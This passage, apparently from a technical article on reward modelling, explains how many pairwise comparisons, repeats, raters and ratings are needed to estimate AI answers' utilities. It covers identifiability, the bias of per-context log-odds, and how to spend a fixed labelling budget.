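More comparisons make separation less likely. For utilities that are weighted sums of d fixed features, Li and Xu prove that a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists with high probability once the number of comparisons exceeds a multiple of

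B³ × μ × d^(3/2)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here B is an upper limit on the odds of any choice in the compared pairs, and μ measures how unevenly the comparisons cover the features (it equals 1 when coverage is even). Ten times as many features require about 32 times as many comparisons. Raising the limit on the odds from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1 multiplies the requirement by 27. For the largest error in any compared gap to be close to the theoretical minimum, the number of comparisons has to grow roughly with d².

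These conditions are sufficient, so a smaller dataset may be enough, and the theorem leaves the constant unspecified. A developer can use it to see how the number of labels grows, but not to work out how many to buy.

### Items that never meet

Two answers that no rater compares directly can still share a scale if a chain of compared pairs connects them. Without such a chain, the answers fall into separate groups. Adding 10 to every score in one group leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the choices don't determine how scores in different groups compare.

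A chain of comparisons linking all the items is enough to identify their scores when the choice frequencies are exact. With a finite sample, estimating a separate finite score for each item also requires Ford's condition, which says that however we divide the items into two sets, each set must contain an item that beat one from the other set at least once. Long chains also give imprecise estimates. If ten links connect two answers, and each link has a hundred choices at p = 0.73, the standard error of the gap between the two answers' scores is 0.71.

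Li and Xu show that shared features can connect groups of answers that no comparison links. Suppose raters compare a plain answer with one that is accurate and friendly, and prefer the second with log-odds of 1.5. They also compare an answer that is only accurate with one that is only friendly, and prefer the accurate one with log-odds of 0.5. If an answer's utility is the sum of the values of its features, accuracy and friendliness together are worth 1.5, and accuracy is worth 0.5 more than friendliness. Accuracy is therefore worth 1.0 and friendliness 0.5, which puts all four answers on one scale. If friendliness is worth more in an accurate answer than in an inaccurate one, this calculation gives the wrong values.

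### Repeats by one person on one task

When raters value different things, pooled choices can favour the wrong answer however many raters there are. In the 70/30 example, 70% of raters gain 1 from the new answer and 30% lose 3, so it wins most choices even though it lowers average utility by 0.2. Repeated choices by the same person can correct this.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeated comparisons are needed to rank two AI models by average utility when the averages differ by at least ε. They consider many contexts, each consisting of one person with one task. In each context, the person compares the same two models n times. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can vary between contexts in any way, that all raters have the same known consistency k, and that their repeated choices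 are independent.

Averaging the most likely utility gap from each context fails if each gap is first restricted to the possible range from −1 to 1, because the restriction introduces a bias. If the true gap is 1, sampling error can push the estimate down but not up. With k = 1 and ten repeats, the estimate averages 0.74, and even with a thousand repeats it averages only 0.97.

Suppose one model beats another by 1 in 30% of contexts and loses by 0.4 in the rest, so it is better by 0.02 on average. With ten repeats per context, this method would still estimate that it is worse by about 0.02, and adding contexts would only make the wrong answer more certain. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of repeats per context, so Aiyer and Shao find that the method needs a number of repeats proportional to 1/ε² to reduce the bias to ε.

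A better method comes from writing the log-odds as a series:

ln(p/(1−p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

where q = 1 − p. The probability that a rater picks the first model k times in a row is p to the power k when k counts choices, so a developer can estimate each term from runs of identical choices. With n repeats, the first n terms are available. Averaging over contexts causes no bias in those terms, and what remains of the series shrinks exponentially as n grows, provided the utility gaps are bounded.

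Aiyer and Shao obtain the same result by replacing the log-odds in each context with a difference between two harmonic sums. If the first model wins W times out of n, the estimate (multiplied by the raters' consistency) is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−W))

Seven wins out of ten give 0.76 instead of 0.85, and ten out of ten give 2.93 instead of infinity. These values are meaningful only when averaged over many contexts. In the 70/30 example, the true average is −0.2, but with one choice per rater the estimate is 0.05, which still favours the new answer. The estimate first becomes negative at eight repeats, and reaches −0.04 at ten and −0.13 at twenty.

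The number of repeats this method needs grows only with log(1/ε), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in general. With n repeats, the data determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that match on all of these averages but rank the models in opposite orders. In their bound, each extra repeat multiplies the average gap that can remain hidden by about tanh(k/4), where k is the raters' consistency. This factor is 0.24 at k = 1 but 0.99 at k = 10. Very consistent raters therefore need many more repeats, because they rarely make the errors that reveal the size of a gap.

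Not every context needs the maximum number of repeats. Another method draws the number of repeats for each context at random, usually stops early, and gives the rare long runs extra weight to compensate. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 choices per context. It still needs many contexts, with the number proportional to 1/ε².

This makes repeats look feasible, but only if people will provide them. In a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes could be on different prompts. A rater who remembers an earlier choice and repeats it would also violate the assumption that choices are independent. Aiyer and Shao tested the methods only on simulated choices, some based on scores fitted to Arena votes.

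### How many labels are correct

With one label per pair, the quality of the data depends on how often raters pick the better answer. Sun and colleagues calculate this rate for normally distributed utilities and find that it depends only on the squared consistency times the variance in utility.

| Squared consistency × variance | Labels that favour the better answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
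| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

Doubling the raters' consistency therefore has the same effect as doubling the spread of the answers' utilities, so a developer can either train the raters or sample more varied answers. Sun and colleagues define the variance as the variance of a single answer's utility, but their figures match the variance of the gap between two answers' utilities, which is twice as large. Under their definition, accuracy would range from about 73% to 88%.

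Higher accuracy doesn't mean more information about spacing, since error-free labels reveal only the order.

### Spending a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget has several ways to spend it, and each reduces a different kind of uncertainty.

| Extra data | What it helps to estimate | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs with one label each | How utility depends on the features of an answer | Whether the choice model is correct |
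| More raters for each pair | The share of the population that prefers each answer | How large each rater's gap is |
| Repeats by the same rater | That rater's own log-odds | How much other raters differ |
| Comparisons across prompts | The relative zeros of different prompts | Whether their units match |
| Ratings of single answers | The level of each answer relative to a threshold | Small differences between good answers |

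If the model is correct, repeating a pair has no special value for estimating feature weights. Each choice contributes information in proportion to p(1−p) and the squared difference in features, whether the pair is old or new. New pairs are usually better because they cover more features. Coverage should also be even. In the example with accuracy and friendliness, if choices on both pairs are equally informative, splitting them nine to one instead of equally makes the total squared error in the weights about 2.8 times as large. Li and Xu discuss ways to choose pairs that minimise this total.

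Repeated choices are valuable for testing the model because a single label doesn't give a usable frequency for its pair. But a test can take many of them. In the earlier mixture of hasty and careful raters, the log-odds of the two smaller gaps added up to 2.62, while the log-odds of the larger gap were 2.23. Each of the three pairs needs about 650 choices for this discrepancy to be twice its standard error. That is feasible for a small audit but not for a whole training set.

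Choosing between more raters and more repeats involves a trade-off. If m raters each make n choices about a pair, the variance of the estimated average gap is roughly

V/m + 1/(m n p(1−p))

where V is the variance of the raters' true gaps. With V = 1, p near 0.73 and a budget of 1,000 choices, ten raters with a hundred repeats each give a standard error of 0.32. A hundred raters with ten repeats each give 0.12. It is therefore better to recruit more raters and ask each for only a few repeats, as long as there are enough repeats to control the bias. In the 70/30 example, ten repeats still leave a bias of 0.16.

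Sun and colleagues tested comparisons between answers to different prompts, using 40,000 labels from existing reward models in place of human raters. They judged each trained model by how well it picked the best of 500 answers to a prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts worked better than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to a prompt were similar in quality. The advantage largely disappeared when they paired the best and worst of ten answers to the same prompt, which suggests that it came from larger gaps in quality and cleaner labels. The test measured only how well the models ordered answers to the same prompt, and comparing a poem with a diagnosis may be harder for people than for a reward model.

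Ratings can be cheaper than comparisons and quickly give an idea of how good an answer is. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method that decides after every judgement whether to buy a thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating or a comparison, aiming for the largest reduction in the expected loss from selecting the wrong items per unit of budget. In the paper's main simulations, a rating cost 1 and was right 75% of the time, a comparison cost 2 or 3 and was right 85% of the time, and the budget was 4 per item.

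In the most fully described example, the method used the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, spreading them almost evenly at first and then concentrating on the better items. It then moved gradually to comparisons between items near the cutoff. Across the simulations, ratings alone lost between 1.34 and 15.9 times as much utility as the mixture of ratings and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when each comparison used 2 units of the budget. Raising this to 3 units increased the loss by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mixture.

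Goldberger and Rudi warn that a method that only minimises uncertainty about each item's utility will collect too many ratings. Ratings can measure the items' average utility, which comparisons can't, but that average doesn't affect which items are best. It also doesn't affect training on answers to a single prompt, which depends only on the differences between their utilities.

Their method selects the best few items, so it does little to measure the gaps between poor ones. A developer who wanted a full scale could use the same sequence, first sorting answers into rough levels with cheap ratings, then repeatedly comparing neighbouring answers where raters pick the same one about 73–91% of the time. None of the work described here has tested this on human raters, and it would still require them to apply the rating threshold in the same way to every kind of prompt.
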